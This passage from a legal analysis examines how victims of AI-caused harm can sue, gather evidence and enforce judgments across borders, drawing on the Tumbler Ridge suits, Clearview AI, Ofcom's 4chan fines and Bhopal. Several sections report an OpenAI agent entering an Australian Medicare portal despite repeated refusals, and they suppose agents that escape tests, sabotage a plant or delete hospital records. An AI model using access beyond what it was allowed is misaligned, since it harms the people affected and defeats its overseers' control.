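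For ordinary damages, the most important case is probably *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985). Kansas courts had applied Kansas law to the claims of about 28,000 people who were owed gas royalties, although about 97% of them had no apparent connection to Kansas apart from the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that a state can't apply its own law to a claim unless it has significant contacts with that claim.

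### The EU's AI Act and data protection law

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act bases the law's reach mainly on access to the European market, so a company that places a general-purpose model on that market has to obey the Act wherever it is based. Offering a model for free can count if the company does so in the course of business. A developer that trains its model and keeps its servers in Texas is therefore covered once it offers the model to customers in Paris.

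The Act also covers foreign companies that supply or use an AI system if its output is used in the EU. Suppose a Munich employer sends job applications to a contractor in India, which ranks them with software that isn't sold in Europe. The employer uses the ranking in Munich, so the Act applies to the contractor. Without this rule, European companies could avoid the Act by outsourcing. It is less clear whether the Act applies if output reaches Europe by accident. The article requires only that the output "is used" there, whereas the Act's preamble refers to output intended for use there.

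The output rule applies to AI systems, while the duties for developers of general-purpose models apply only if the developer places the model on the market. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. If the June agent had entered a French health portal, OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not cover an unreleased model. France could argue that a research task on the live internet was a real-world test, but it would still have to show that the model was on the EU market or that its output was used in the EU. If it succeeded, the regulator could impose fines and market restrictions, but the Act does not give victims a right to damages.

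Under Article 3, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company processes personal data in the context of the activities of an office or other establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. It also covers companies with no EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what those people do there. To count as an offer, there must be evidence that the company intends to serve people in the EU, such as prices in euros. A website that people in the EU can open is not enough by itself.

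A company can often avoid the GDPR by staying out of Europe's market and not monitoring people there. That limit is fair to small foreign businesses, but it would work badly in a strict liability statute, because an AI agent can harm people in a country its developer never intended to serve.

### The ARCH Act's nexus clause

The Future of Life Institute's draft ARCH Act has a "nexus" clause, which sets out the connection to the state that a case needs. Either of these is enough:

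1. a resident of the state suffered the catastrophic harm, or at least part of it occurred there; "or"
2. the developer deployed the model to the state or offered it there commercially, or somebody accessed it from within the state.

Suppose Vermont enacts the bill, and a Californian developer's AI agent then sabotages a chemical plant in Brazil, killing 150 people, none of them from Vermont. A student in Vermont has used the same model for homework. Read literally, the clause lets the Brazilian families rely on Vermont's law because the student accessed the model from within Vermont, even if her homework had nothing to do with the explosion.

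Supporters might accept this result, because Brazil may have no such statute and a developer that sells worldwide can expect claims from anywhere. But under *Shutts*, Vermont would need a significant connection to the families' claims, and the student's homework is a weak connection. A court would probably read the clause narrowly or refuse to apply it.

The first condition is also broad. If one Vermont resident had died while visiting the plant, the clause would appear to cover the whole catastrophe. Her family would have a much stronger argument for applying Vermont law than the other victims' families would.

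Changing "or" to "and" would exclude too much. An agent from an internal test could shut down hospitals in Vermont even if nobody there had been able to use the model. That case would meet the first condition but not the second, so the victims in Vermont would lose their claim.

A better clause would cover harm in the state, and harm elsewhere if something that happened in the state contributed to it. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in a 2004 case about a worldwide vitamin cartel. It held that foreign buyers could not sue under American antitrust law if their losses were independent of the cartel's effects in the United States.

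The clause also omits the strongest ground for applying California law, that the developer trained or tested the model there. If an unreleased OpenAI model in San Francisco harmed people in Sydney, the victims' lawyers would have to argue that OpenAI's researchers had "accessed" it from within California. The drafter should add training, testing and operation in the state to the list. California might hesitate, since its courts could then receive claims from all over the world and developers could move their tests to Nevada.

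### Which states could act over the Medicare incident

Several governments have a plausible claim to regulate what happened in June:

| Government | Ground | Law | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Territory; perhaps effects | Criminal Code; ordinary negligence law for the cost of investigating | Mental element of the offence; whether access to the files was restricted |
| United States | Nationality; territory if people or servers there ran the agent | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intent; whether use of the portal affects American commerce or communication |
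| California | Territory, because OpenAI is based there | Public nuisance and unfair competition law | Whether those laws protect a foreign government |
| Another country, if the servers were there | Territory | Its own hacking law | Little local harm |

Australia's geographical rules are easy to satisfy. Section 478.1 of its Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence. Under the "Category A" jurisdiction that applies to this offence, a foreign company can commit it if any of the company's conduct, or a result of that conduct, occurs in Australia. The Code treats sending an electronic communication from abroad to a point in Australia as conduct occurring partly in Australia. The agent's requests to the portal would probably count if a court attributed them to OpenAI.

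The Code gives two protections to foreigners who act wholly abroad. They have a defence if the country where they acted has no corresponding offence, and the Attorney-General must consent to the prosecution. If OpenAI's conduct was partly in Australia, neither protection applies. The defence would probably fail anyway, because the United States has its own hacking statute.

The offence itself is harder to establish. Data are "restricted" only if an access control system limits who can reach them. If the portal let every visitor in as a guest, OpenAI could argue that the data were not restricted. Albanese's account of repeated refusals suggests that they were, and the agent's logs would help to settle the question. The prosecution would also have to prove that OpenAI intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*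 (2026) cites the Guardian as reporting that OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident.

American prosecutors would need the foreign-computer clause even if the agent ran entirely in California, because the computer it entered was in Australia. They could argue that the portal is part of foreign communication because people in the United States use it over the internet. If both countries wanted to prosecute, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime would require them to consult, where appropriate, about which should prosecute first.

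California has included the incident in its suit against OpenAI. California courts presume that state laws do not apply to events elsewhere, but they have let nonresidents sue under the state's unfair competition law over wrongdoing in California. The attorney general will therefore want to focus on how OpenAI ran its tests in San Francisco.

Australia is also considering new law. The prime minister's department set up a review that covered, among other things, whether existing offences and penalties were sufficient (PM&C, *Terms of Reference*). On November 10, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One is to consider making it an offence for a company to develop a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

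Under the Code's ordinary rules, a result in Australia can establish jurisdiction only if it is an element of the offence. If the offence consisted only of failing to take reasonable steps, a developer could argue that its failure happened entirely in San Francisco. Parliament could avoid this argument by making harm in Australia an element of the offence, or by choosing the Code's "Category D" jurisdiction, which applies wherever the conduct and its result occur.

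## Choosing a court and obtaining the evidence

Even when a country's law covers a claimant's loss, she still has to choose a court. She can usually consider suing where the harm happened or in the developer's own country, where it keeps its money and records. The victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, sued OpenAI in California, where the company is based. OpenAI wants them to sue in Canada.

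A court in the victim's country is convenient for her and for local witnesses, but its jurisdiction over the developer may be in doubt. A court in the developer's home country can order the developer's staff to testify, but the victim has to hire foreign lawyers, and the judge may dismiss the case because it should be heard in her own country.

### When an American court has power over a foreign developer

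A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. Suppose a foreign developer's AI agent shuts down a hospital in Ohio, and the hospital wants to sue there.

In *Daimler v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped a military dictatorship kidnap, torture and kill workers. Daimler sold many cars in California, but the Supreme Court held that those sales did not allow courts there to hear claims unrelated to the state. A company can normally be sued on such claims only where it is "at home", usually where it is incorporated or has its main office. A foreign developer is therefore unlikely to be at home in any American state.

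The hospital can still sue in Ohio if its claim is connected to the developer's business there. *Ford v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021) concerned a woman who died in Montana when the tread separated from a tyre on her Ford Explorer. Ford had made and first sold the car in other states, but it advertised, sold and serviced the same model in Montana, so the Supreme Court let the case go ahead there. A developer that sells its agent to customers in Ohio would be in much the same position.

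The hospital will have more difficulty suing in Ohio if the developer never did business there. Publishing a model's weights for anyone to download may not be enough to give an Ohio court jurisdiction, because the developer generally has to direct its activity at the state. An agent that escapes from a test abroad raises the same problem. The hospital could argue that the agent's actions count as the developer's own, but no court appears to have ruled on that argument.

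Congress could fill some of this gap. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that treated certain payments connected to terrorist attacks, or certain activities in the United States, as consent to lawsuits there. The Court held that the Constitution limits federal courts less tightly than state courts. That statute narrowly addressed attacks on Americans, so *Fuld* does not give Congress power over every foreign software company. But a statute limited to foreign models that cause serious harm in the United States would have a reasonable chance of being upheld.

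The hospital must also deliver its legal papers to the developer. Delivery abroad often goes through a foreign government office under the Hague Service Convention, which can take months. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would let the hospital skip that step by requiring foreign developers to appoint an American agent to accept the papers. But appointing an agent does not necessarily give the court power over the developer. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law that treats a company's registration as consent to lawsuits in the state. A statute could similarly treat appointing an agent as consent to claims over harm in the United States. It would also need a penalty, such as a ban on sales, for developers that do not appoint one.

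### Bhopal and forum non conveniens

A defendant that asks an American court to decline a case under forum non conveniens must show that another country's courts are available and adequate, and that convenience and the public interest strongly favour them.

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and injured hundreds of thousands. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the plant. India passed a law that let its government represent the victims and then sued Union Carbide in New York. India's lawyers argued that Indian courts could not handle such a case.

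Judge John Keenan disagreed and dismissed the claims in 1986. Most of the witnesses and records were in India, Indian staff had run the plant, and India had the greater interest in the safety of its people. He set three conditions for Union Carbide: it had to accept the Indian courts' jurisdiction and give up any defence that the claims were too late; agree to pay an Indian judgment that met basic standards of fairness; and hand over evidence under American rules.

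An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1987 but removed the last two conditions. It thought the promise to pay was unnecessary because New York law already provided for enforcing foreign judgments, and it thought the evidence rule was unfair unless it applied to both sides.

India had claimed about $3 billion, but in February 1989 its Supreme Court ordered a settlement of $470 million. Officials eventually approved compensation for more than 570,000 people, so the original sum came to a little over $800 each. India's Supreme Court had adopted absolute liability for hazardous industries only seven months after Keenan's ruling. This gave the victims an unusually favourable rule to argue from, but their case moved slowly and most of the defendant's assets were abroad.

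More favourable American law does little to keep a victim's case in the United States. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a representative of the estates of five Scottish passengers killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the American manufacturers in the United States, partly because Scottish law did not offer strict liability. The Supreme Court held that a less favourable foreign law should not normally carry substantial weight when a court decides whether to send a case abroad, unless the foreign remedy is so poor that it is "no remedy at all". It also gave less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to an American's.

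### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account over violent content in June 2025 without telling the police, and she had opened a second one. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two employees who reviewed the first account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for a report. Gulf News reports that the account would meet the threshold under the company's later rules.

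The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI first in British Columbia, as Fortune's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reported in March. By the end of April, one victim had dropped her Canadian suit to pursue the claim in California, according to The Star's *Families of Canadian mass shooting victims sue OpenAI, CEO Altman* (2026), and families had filed seven suits there.

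Their lawyers explained the choice in a statement that CP24 (2026) quotes. In British Columbia, the estates of the murdered children cannot claim damages from OpenAI, and the children's relatives can usually recover nothing under the province's Family Compensation Act. The largest punitive award in Canadian history is C$1.5 million. Canada's Supreme Court capped damages for pain and suffering at C$100,000 in the 1970s, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Broader remedies, no caps on damages*, and inflation has since raised the cap to more than C$400,000. California does not cap damages for wrongful death outside medical malpractice, law professor Christopher Robinette told CFJC Today.

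On September 2, students and others who were present at the shooting filed thirty more complaints, according to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's walking away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On September 21, the province and the local school district also sued. They accuse OpenAI and Sam Altman of negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and supplying a defective product, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. They want an injunction and the cost of a new school.

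OpenAI has asked the federal court in San Francisco to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge cases so that they can be heard in British Columbia. It argues that the police, doctors, school officials and much of the evidence about causation are there, beyond the reach of a Californian subpoena (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). It also says that the cases involve the province's policies on guns, schools and mental health. The company says in a filing that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's (quoted in Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

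The province replied that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States, as Capriel (2026) reported in November. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, had already said that the province chose California because that is where OpenAI decided not to call the police.

Both sides are right about where the evidence is, because they are describing different parts of the case. OpenAI's records and employees can show whether it should have reported the account. Canadian police and doctors can help show whether a report would have prevented the shooting, which the families must also prove. The province can weaken OpenAI's argument by promising to make its officials available, but it can't make that promise for the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), a federal force.

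The families could also lose their strict liability claim if OpenAI's motion succeeds. To recover from the maker of a defective product, an injured person who has no contract with the maker generally has to prove negligence in British Columbia but not in California. *Piper* suggests that losing strict liability will not be enough to keep the case in California. The parents who could recover nothing in British Columbia have a better argument, because for them the Canadian remedy may be no remedy at all.

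They can also point to a 2011 decision of the federal appeals court that covers California. It revived a pollution suit by Peruvian villagers and a Californian nonprofit against Occidental Petroleum, which then had its headquarters in Los Angeles. The court gave weight to the fact that the company was resisting a suit in its home town.

As of December 5, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on OpenAI's motion, which she is due to hear on December 17. OpenAI has separately asked her to reject all 41 suits on the merits, arguing in part that it had no duty to warn the police. Even if the cases stay in California, she could decide that British Columbia's law governs some questions, including damages. The families' lawyers therefore need to win on which law applies as well as on which court hears the case.

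### OpenAI's opposite argument in Ontario

In another Canadian case, OpenAI argued that an American court would be better. Canadian news publishers, including the Toronto Star's owner and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, sued it in Ontario for copying their articles to train its models. OpenAI said that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there and had done the alleged copying and training elsewhere, according to Castanet's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*.

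In *Toronto Star Newspapers et al v. OpenAI et al* (2025), an Ontario Superior Court of Justice judge let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claims against four OpenAI entities (Sookman, 2025). Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, argues that she overlooked leading cases on jurisdiction. Ontario's Court of Appeal nevertheless upheld her decision in November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

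An Ontario court needs a "real and substantial connection" to the dispute. At the jurisdiction stage, a claimant need only show a good arguable case that a recognised connection exists, such as a business or a wrongful act in the province. Bennett Jones' *Ontario Court Of Appeal Confirms Jurisdiction Over OpenAI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's contracts, advertising and licensing in Ontario were enough, even without an office there. The court also kept some parent companies in the case because they might have profited from their subsidiaries' alleged wrongs.

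OpenAI then had to show that the United States was clearly the more appropriate forum, and it failed. Belmore Law's *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use* reports that the first judge had noted that the claims involved Canadian law, that there was no parallel American case and that nothing suggested a judgment would be unenforceable. OpenAI warned of inconsistent rulings in the two countries. Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) reports the appeal court's answer that the concern is conflicting decisions on the facts of the same case, and that courts may reach different conclusions on new legal questions.

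The company's two positions can both be legally coherent because the test depends on the dispute. A copyright case about training can depend largely on what engineers and servers did in the United States. A shooting case needs evidence from police officers, doctors and teachers from British Columbia, and the publishers' suit has no equivalent witnesses.

But OpenAI emphasised where it acted in the Ontario case and where people were hurt in the California case. If the place of training matters in Ontario, the place where managers decided not to call the police should matter in California. The plaintiffs can make this point to Judge Corley, though it probably won't decide the motion. American courts sometimes hold a party to an earlier argument, but normally only if the argument succeeded, and OpenAI lost in Ontario.

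Canadian courts also decline cases in favour of foreign courts when the defendant is based in Canada. In April 2026, Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld a refusal to hear claims about abuses at a Tanzanian mine owned by a subsidiary of Barrick Gold, a Toronto company. Key witnesses were in Tanzania, and an Ontario court could not compel them to testify (Polyzogopoulos, 2026, *Court of Appeal Summaries (April 6 – April 10)*). That reasoning favours OpenAI in California. The families' best answer is that the decision they complain about was made in San Francisco.

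The Ontario ruling makes it easier for Canadians to sue a foreign developer at home. It is also somewhat unhelpful to the Tumbler Ridge families, because it supports OpenAI's claim that a Canadian court is available to them. However, British Columbia has its own jurisdiction statute, and its courts are not bound by Ontario's.

A claimant who is about to lose a forum motion should ask the judge to attach conditions to the dismissal, as Keenan did. The developer should have to:

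- accept the foreign court's jurisdiction;
- give up any time limit that expired while the American case was pending;
- produce its American records and current employees;
- let the claimant return if the foreign court refuses the case.

She can also ask the developer to promise in writing to pay a final judgment. An American judge might not require this after the Bhopal appeal, but a developer that wants the case moved may agree.

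### Chat logs and safety records

British Columbia asked OpenAI for Van Rootselaar's conversations before it sued, and the company refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). By mid-November, the full chat history, more than 4,000 pages and 29,000 messages, was under seal in the Californian court's file.

On December 3, Judge Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the material secret. The company had relied on the RCMP's investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, an American statute that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked her to seal anything, and that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also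 found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT.

That last finding could help other claimants. American courts have generally held that the Act bars providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages in response to a private party's subpoena. If the Act covered chatbots, a developer could cite it to withhold the conversations a victim needs most. But the judge was deciding whether to seal documents already in the file, and another company might offer better evidence that the Act applies.

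The California judge allowed the parties to hide operational advice on making explosives and other weapons, along with one name in the province's complaint. She refused the plaintiffs' request to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, because a central issue is how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems. The rest of the complaints must be public by December 8, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). The judge gave the parties seven days to discuss redactions to the full logs and another 14 to file a joint request.

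The logs show only what the user and the chatbot wrote. To prove what the company knew, the families need the alerts, the reviewers' notes, the messages in which managers decided not to report, and the policy in force at the time. A victim of a runaway agent would need the agent's action logs, records of its instructions and network access, and any earlier warnings. Companies routinely delete old data, so as soon as she suspects a developer's involvement, her lawyer should demand in writing that it preserve these records.

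### Evidence in another country

American procedure gives claimants broad access to a company's documents before trial and lets them question several of its employees under oath. Canadian courts also order parties to disclose documents, but they usually allow questioning of only one representative per company. The difference matters most when the important witness is an engineer who has since left the company.

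A claimant who sues outside the United States can use an American court to get evidence. A federal statute, section 1782 of Title 28, lets a judge order a person in the district to testify or produce documents for a foreign case. If Judge Corley dismisses the Tumbler Ridge suits, the families could sue in British Columbia and ask the San Francisco court to order a former OpenAI employee to testify. The judge may refuse, and is less likely to order OpenAI itself to provide evidence, because OpenAI would be a party to the Canadian case and the court there could order it directly.

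In the other direction, a claimant can use the Hague Evidence Convention, which lets a court in one member country ask the authorities in another to collect evidence. Many members refuse requests for the broad document searches that Americans call discovery. Canada has not joined, so Judge Corley would have to formally ask a Canadian court for help in obtaining testimony from an unwilling police officer there. Such a request is possible but slow, which supports OpenAI's argument about witnesses.

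If a foreign developer is a party to an American case, the claimant may not need the Hague Evidence Convention. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a judge can order a foreign party to produce documents directly. The developer may object that its own country forbids this. Chinese law, for example, bars companies from giving foreign courts data stored in China without official approval. The judge would weigh that law against the need for the evidence, and if the developer refused to produce it, could tell the jury to assume it would have hurt the developer's case.

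Police and prosecutors, but not private claimants, can use mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to gather evidence for a criminal case. Requests often take many months, so logs may disappear unless the police also ask for them to be preserved. Australia has an agreement with the United States that speeds this up by letting investigators send some orders directly to American technology companies. But it covers only offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years in prison, and the basic offence that might apply to the Medicare incident has a maximum of two.

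A regulator can sometimes get records without suing. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to hand over records of the shooter's use of ChatGPT, according to Infobae. A victim may later be able to use what the regulator publishes, but confidentiality rules can keep the underlying documents from her.

### Arbitration and forum clauses

Many AI companies' terms require users to bring claims in private arbitration or a named court. Van Rootselaar had to accept OpenAI's terms to use ChatGPT, but being at school did not bind the people she shot to those terms. A user's estate is in a weaker position than the victims because it usually takes over the user's contract along with the user's claims.

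Even users can sometimes avoid such a clause. In 2017, the Supreme Court of Canada let a British Columbia woman sue Facebook for breach of privacy in her home province, despite terms that required disputes to be heard in California. In 2020, it refused to enforce a clause that required an Uber driver in Ontario to pay about US$14,500 to begin arbitration in the Netherlands. EU law generally lets consumers sue in their home country. American courts are much more willing to enforce arbitration clauses against consumers.

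Businesses get less protection. If a Munich hospital's contract with an American developer names a court in San Francisco, the hospital will probably have to sue there to recover the cost of restoring its deleted records. The hospital's patient, who never signed the contract, could sue in Munich. The issue did not arise in the publishers' suit in Ontario because neither side relied on an arbitration clause, as the publishers' lawyers, Lenczner Slaght (2025), point out. A company that wants the option of suing in a local court should negotiate for it before signing.

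## Enforcing judgments, fines and orders abroad

Suppose the stroke patient in Munich, whose records an AI agent deleted, wins €2 million from the agent's American developer. The developer refuses to pay and keeps its money in California, where a German bailiff has no power. She can ask a California court to enforce the judgment, and it probably will. A German regulator could not count on the same help with a fine, and a German prosecutor would have to ask the United States to extradite a manager.

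### Recognition of private judgments

In the United States, state law mostly governs the recognition of foreign judgments. California and many other states have adopted a uniform act on foreign money judgments. The patient would sue for recognition, normally within ten years, and would not have to prove again that the agent was defective. If she succeeded, she could seize the developer's bank accounts in California as if she had won the original case there.

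The developer would have several possible defences, including that:

- the German court had no jurisdiction over it;
- it did not learn of the case in time to defend itself;
- fraud prevented it from presenting its case;
- German courts in general are not impartial or do not offer due process;
- the judgment is repugnant to American public policy.

The last one requires more than a difference between the two countries' laws. California makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, so its judges could hardly call the German rule repugnant. Jurisdiction is usually the developer's best defence, especially if it ignored the German case. A developer that contested the merits in Munich without objecting to jurisdiction has normally lost that defence. A claimant should therefore serve her papers exactly as the treaties require, even on a developer that has said it will not appear.

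The uniform act covers only money judgments. If the Munich court had also ordered the developer to build a 30-day delay into its deletion feature, the claimant would have to rely on the California judge's general discretion to respect foreign orders.

### The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention

The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 is meant to make the recognition of foreign judgments more predictable. It binds the EU (except Denmark), the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Uruguay and a few smaller European states. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed, so it does not yet help claimants enforce foreign judgments against developers in those two countries.

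Even if both countries joined the convention, it would not cover many AI claims. It applies only to civil and commercial matters, so it excludes regulators' fines. It also excludes defamation, privacy, intellectual property and nuclear damage. A court may refuse to enforce the part of an award that punishes the defendant and does not compensate the victim, which is a problem for Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after near misses.

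For accidents, a judgment qualifies if it concerns death, physical injury or damage to tangible property, and if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country of the court. The patient's weak arm is a physical injury, but the developer would argue that its act was designing the agent in California. She would answer that the agent deleted the files on a computer in Munich. A company that lost only data or money could not use this rule.

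A judgment can also qualify if, for example, the developer expressly accepted the court's jurisdiction or the claim arose from the work of its local branch. The convention lets countries recognise more judgments than it requires. To make strict liability judgments enforceable abroad, a drafter could require developers to consent to local jurisdiction as a condition of selling in the local market, though a foreign court might not treat compulsory consent as real consent.

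### Chevron and Ecuador

In 1993, residents of the Ecuadorian Amazon sued the oil company Texaco in New York over pollution. Texaco wanted the case heard in Ecuador, and the New York courts dismissed it on that basis. In 2011, an Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron, which had bought Texaco in 2001, to pay about $18 billion. Ecuador's highest court reduced this to $9.5 billion in 2013.

Chevron had almost no assets in Ecuador, so the plaintiffs had to look elsewhere:

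- In New York, a federal judge found in 2014 that the plaintiffs' American lawyer, Steven Donziger, had obtained the judgment through fraud, including a promised bribe to the Ecuadorian judge. He barred its enforcement in the United States, and an appeals court upheld his ruling in 2016.
- In Canada, the Supreme Court allowed the plaintiffs to seek recognition in Ontario. But in 2018, Ontario's Court of Appeal held that they could not seize the assets of Chevron Canada, a separate company that did not owe them anything.
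- Courts in Brazil and Argentina refused recognition, in part because the dispute had too little connection to their countries.

Donziger's supporters point out that Chevron had paid the main witness to the bribe, a former judge who later admitted exaggerating parts of his story. Chevron's supporters reply that the New York court had much other evidence of fraud. The court did not decide whether the oil had harmed anyone. The residents have collected nothing in either case.

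Most AI victims won't have a fraud finding against them, but they could easily face the defence Chevron used in Canada, because a developer can hold its local contracts and cash in a subsidiary that did not train the model. Victims should therefore find out which company owns the assets before suing, and name that company as a defendant if there is a proper claim against it.

### Why courts don't collect foreign fines

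Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Most countries follow some version of this rule, and California's recognition act expressly excludes fines and penalties. The usual justification is that a fine is an exercise of government power, which does not extend beyond a country's borders. The rule also spares judges from deciding which foreign governments' policies deserve help, such as whether an Ohio court should collect a fine from a newspaper that insulted a foreign president.

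The rule protects even companies that have broken reasonable laws. Governments can agree on exceptions, and EU countries collect some of each other's fines, but no general agreement of this kind covers American or Chinese AI developers.

Whether a payment is a penalty depends on more than its name. The US Supreme Court held in 1892 that it depends on whether the law punishes an offence against the public or gives a remedy to the person injured. In 2004, an Australian appeals court allowed a receiver to pursue money for customers defrauded in a credit card scheme. The receiver had been appointed after an American regulator brought a case over the fraud. If a statute lets a regulator claim compensation for victims separately from any fine, the regulator therefore has a chance of collecting that compensation abroad.

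### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs of faces from the internet and sells the police a tool for searching them. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022 for breaking data protection law. France fined it another €5.2 million in 2023 for ignoring the French order, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total €95.7 million, and Clearview is not known to have paid any of them.

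Clearview has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there. The authorities therefore have nothing to seize, and they cannot threaten to exclude the company from a market it has already left. The Dutch authority says it is examining whether it can hold the directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, which could put the managers at legal risk if they travel to Europe.

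Britain's data protection regulator fined Clearview a further £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in October 2023 because Clearview's customers were foreign law enforcement agencies, whose work the law did not cover. Two years later, a higher tribunal reversed that ruling. It held that the exclusion protects foreign governments but not a private company that serves them, and it sent the case back for a decision on the remaining issues. The regulator has spent more than three years establishing that British law applies, and if it wins on the remaining issues, it would still have to collect the fine.

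Private plaintiffs did better in the United States, where Clearview is based. People whose faces were in the database sued under Illinois and other laws, and in March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave them a stake then worth about $52 million, or 23% of the company. They took shares because Clearview did not have enough cash.

### Ofcom and 4chan

The British regulator Ofcom has tried to enforce the Online Safety Act against 4chan, an American message board. The site has more than 20 million visitors a month, about 7% of them in the UK, according to *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* by the law firm Katten (2026). When 4chan ignored requests for information, Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026, Ofcom fined it another £520,000, including £450,000 for having no age checks to keep children away from pornography.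 It also threatened further penalties totalling £800 a day (Ofcom, *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*). 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied to Ofcom's demand for payment with an AI-generated picture of a hamster, according to LBC.

4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had meanwhile sued Ofcom in Washington. They argued, among other things, that its demands violated the First Amendment and that it should have used the mutual legal assistance treaty instead of email. Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on September 15, 2026, because a foreign government agency is generally immune from suit in American courts. The forums relied on an exception for commercial activity, but he found that Ofcom was acting as a regulator. In his view, they had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (quoted in Curcio, 2026,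 *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

The ruling did not help Ofcom collect the fines. Contreras did not decide whether they were enforceable, but he remarked that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution and need not enforce foreign penalties. His remarks don't bind other judges, though they follow the usual rule. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026) also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told a parliamentary committee in October that if foreign courts get in the way, there will be a point at which "we won't be able to recover that money".

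Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, and he has an obvious interest in saying so, but the figures are poor for Ofcom. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a report by the political website Guido Fawkes, according to which Dawes said that companies had paid two of eleven fines. Four of the sites that had not paid had blocked British users, and three had changed nothing. (Eleven may be the number of cases rather than fines, since Ofcom had reported 16 fines by March.) LBC reported in June that Ofcom had imposed almost £5.5 million in fines and could confirm receiving only £55,000.

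But fines are also meant to change behaviour. The four sites that left Britain are now closed to British children unless they use a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location. Another pornography provider brought in age checks as Ofcom (2026) fined it £730,000. Byrne himself writes that Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all of them his clients, refused. Open defiance therefore seems to be rare, though the other platforms may not have complied fully.

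Companies with a large British business tend to challenge regulators in British courts. Meta, X and TikTok did so over Ofcom's demands for data and lost, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Frontier developers that sell subscriptions in Britain are more like those companies than like 4chan.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over the launch of ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training on personal data, told users too little, did not check their ages and failed to report a data breach. OpenAI appealed in Rome.

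In March 2025, the Tribunale di Roma suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI on condition that the company provide a bank or insurance guarantee for the whole amount, so the Garante could have collected it if it had won. But on March 18, 2026, the court annulled the fine because the wrong country's regulator had imposed it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

Under the EU's "one-stop shop", a company whose data processing affects several member countries deals mainly with the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Garante opened its sanction proceedings in January 2024, and Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary in February. The Garante then sent the Irish regulator the files on continuing breaches and kept the files on completed ones. The court found no legal basis for this distinction and held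 that any case without a final decision should have moved to Ireland.

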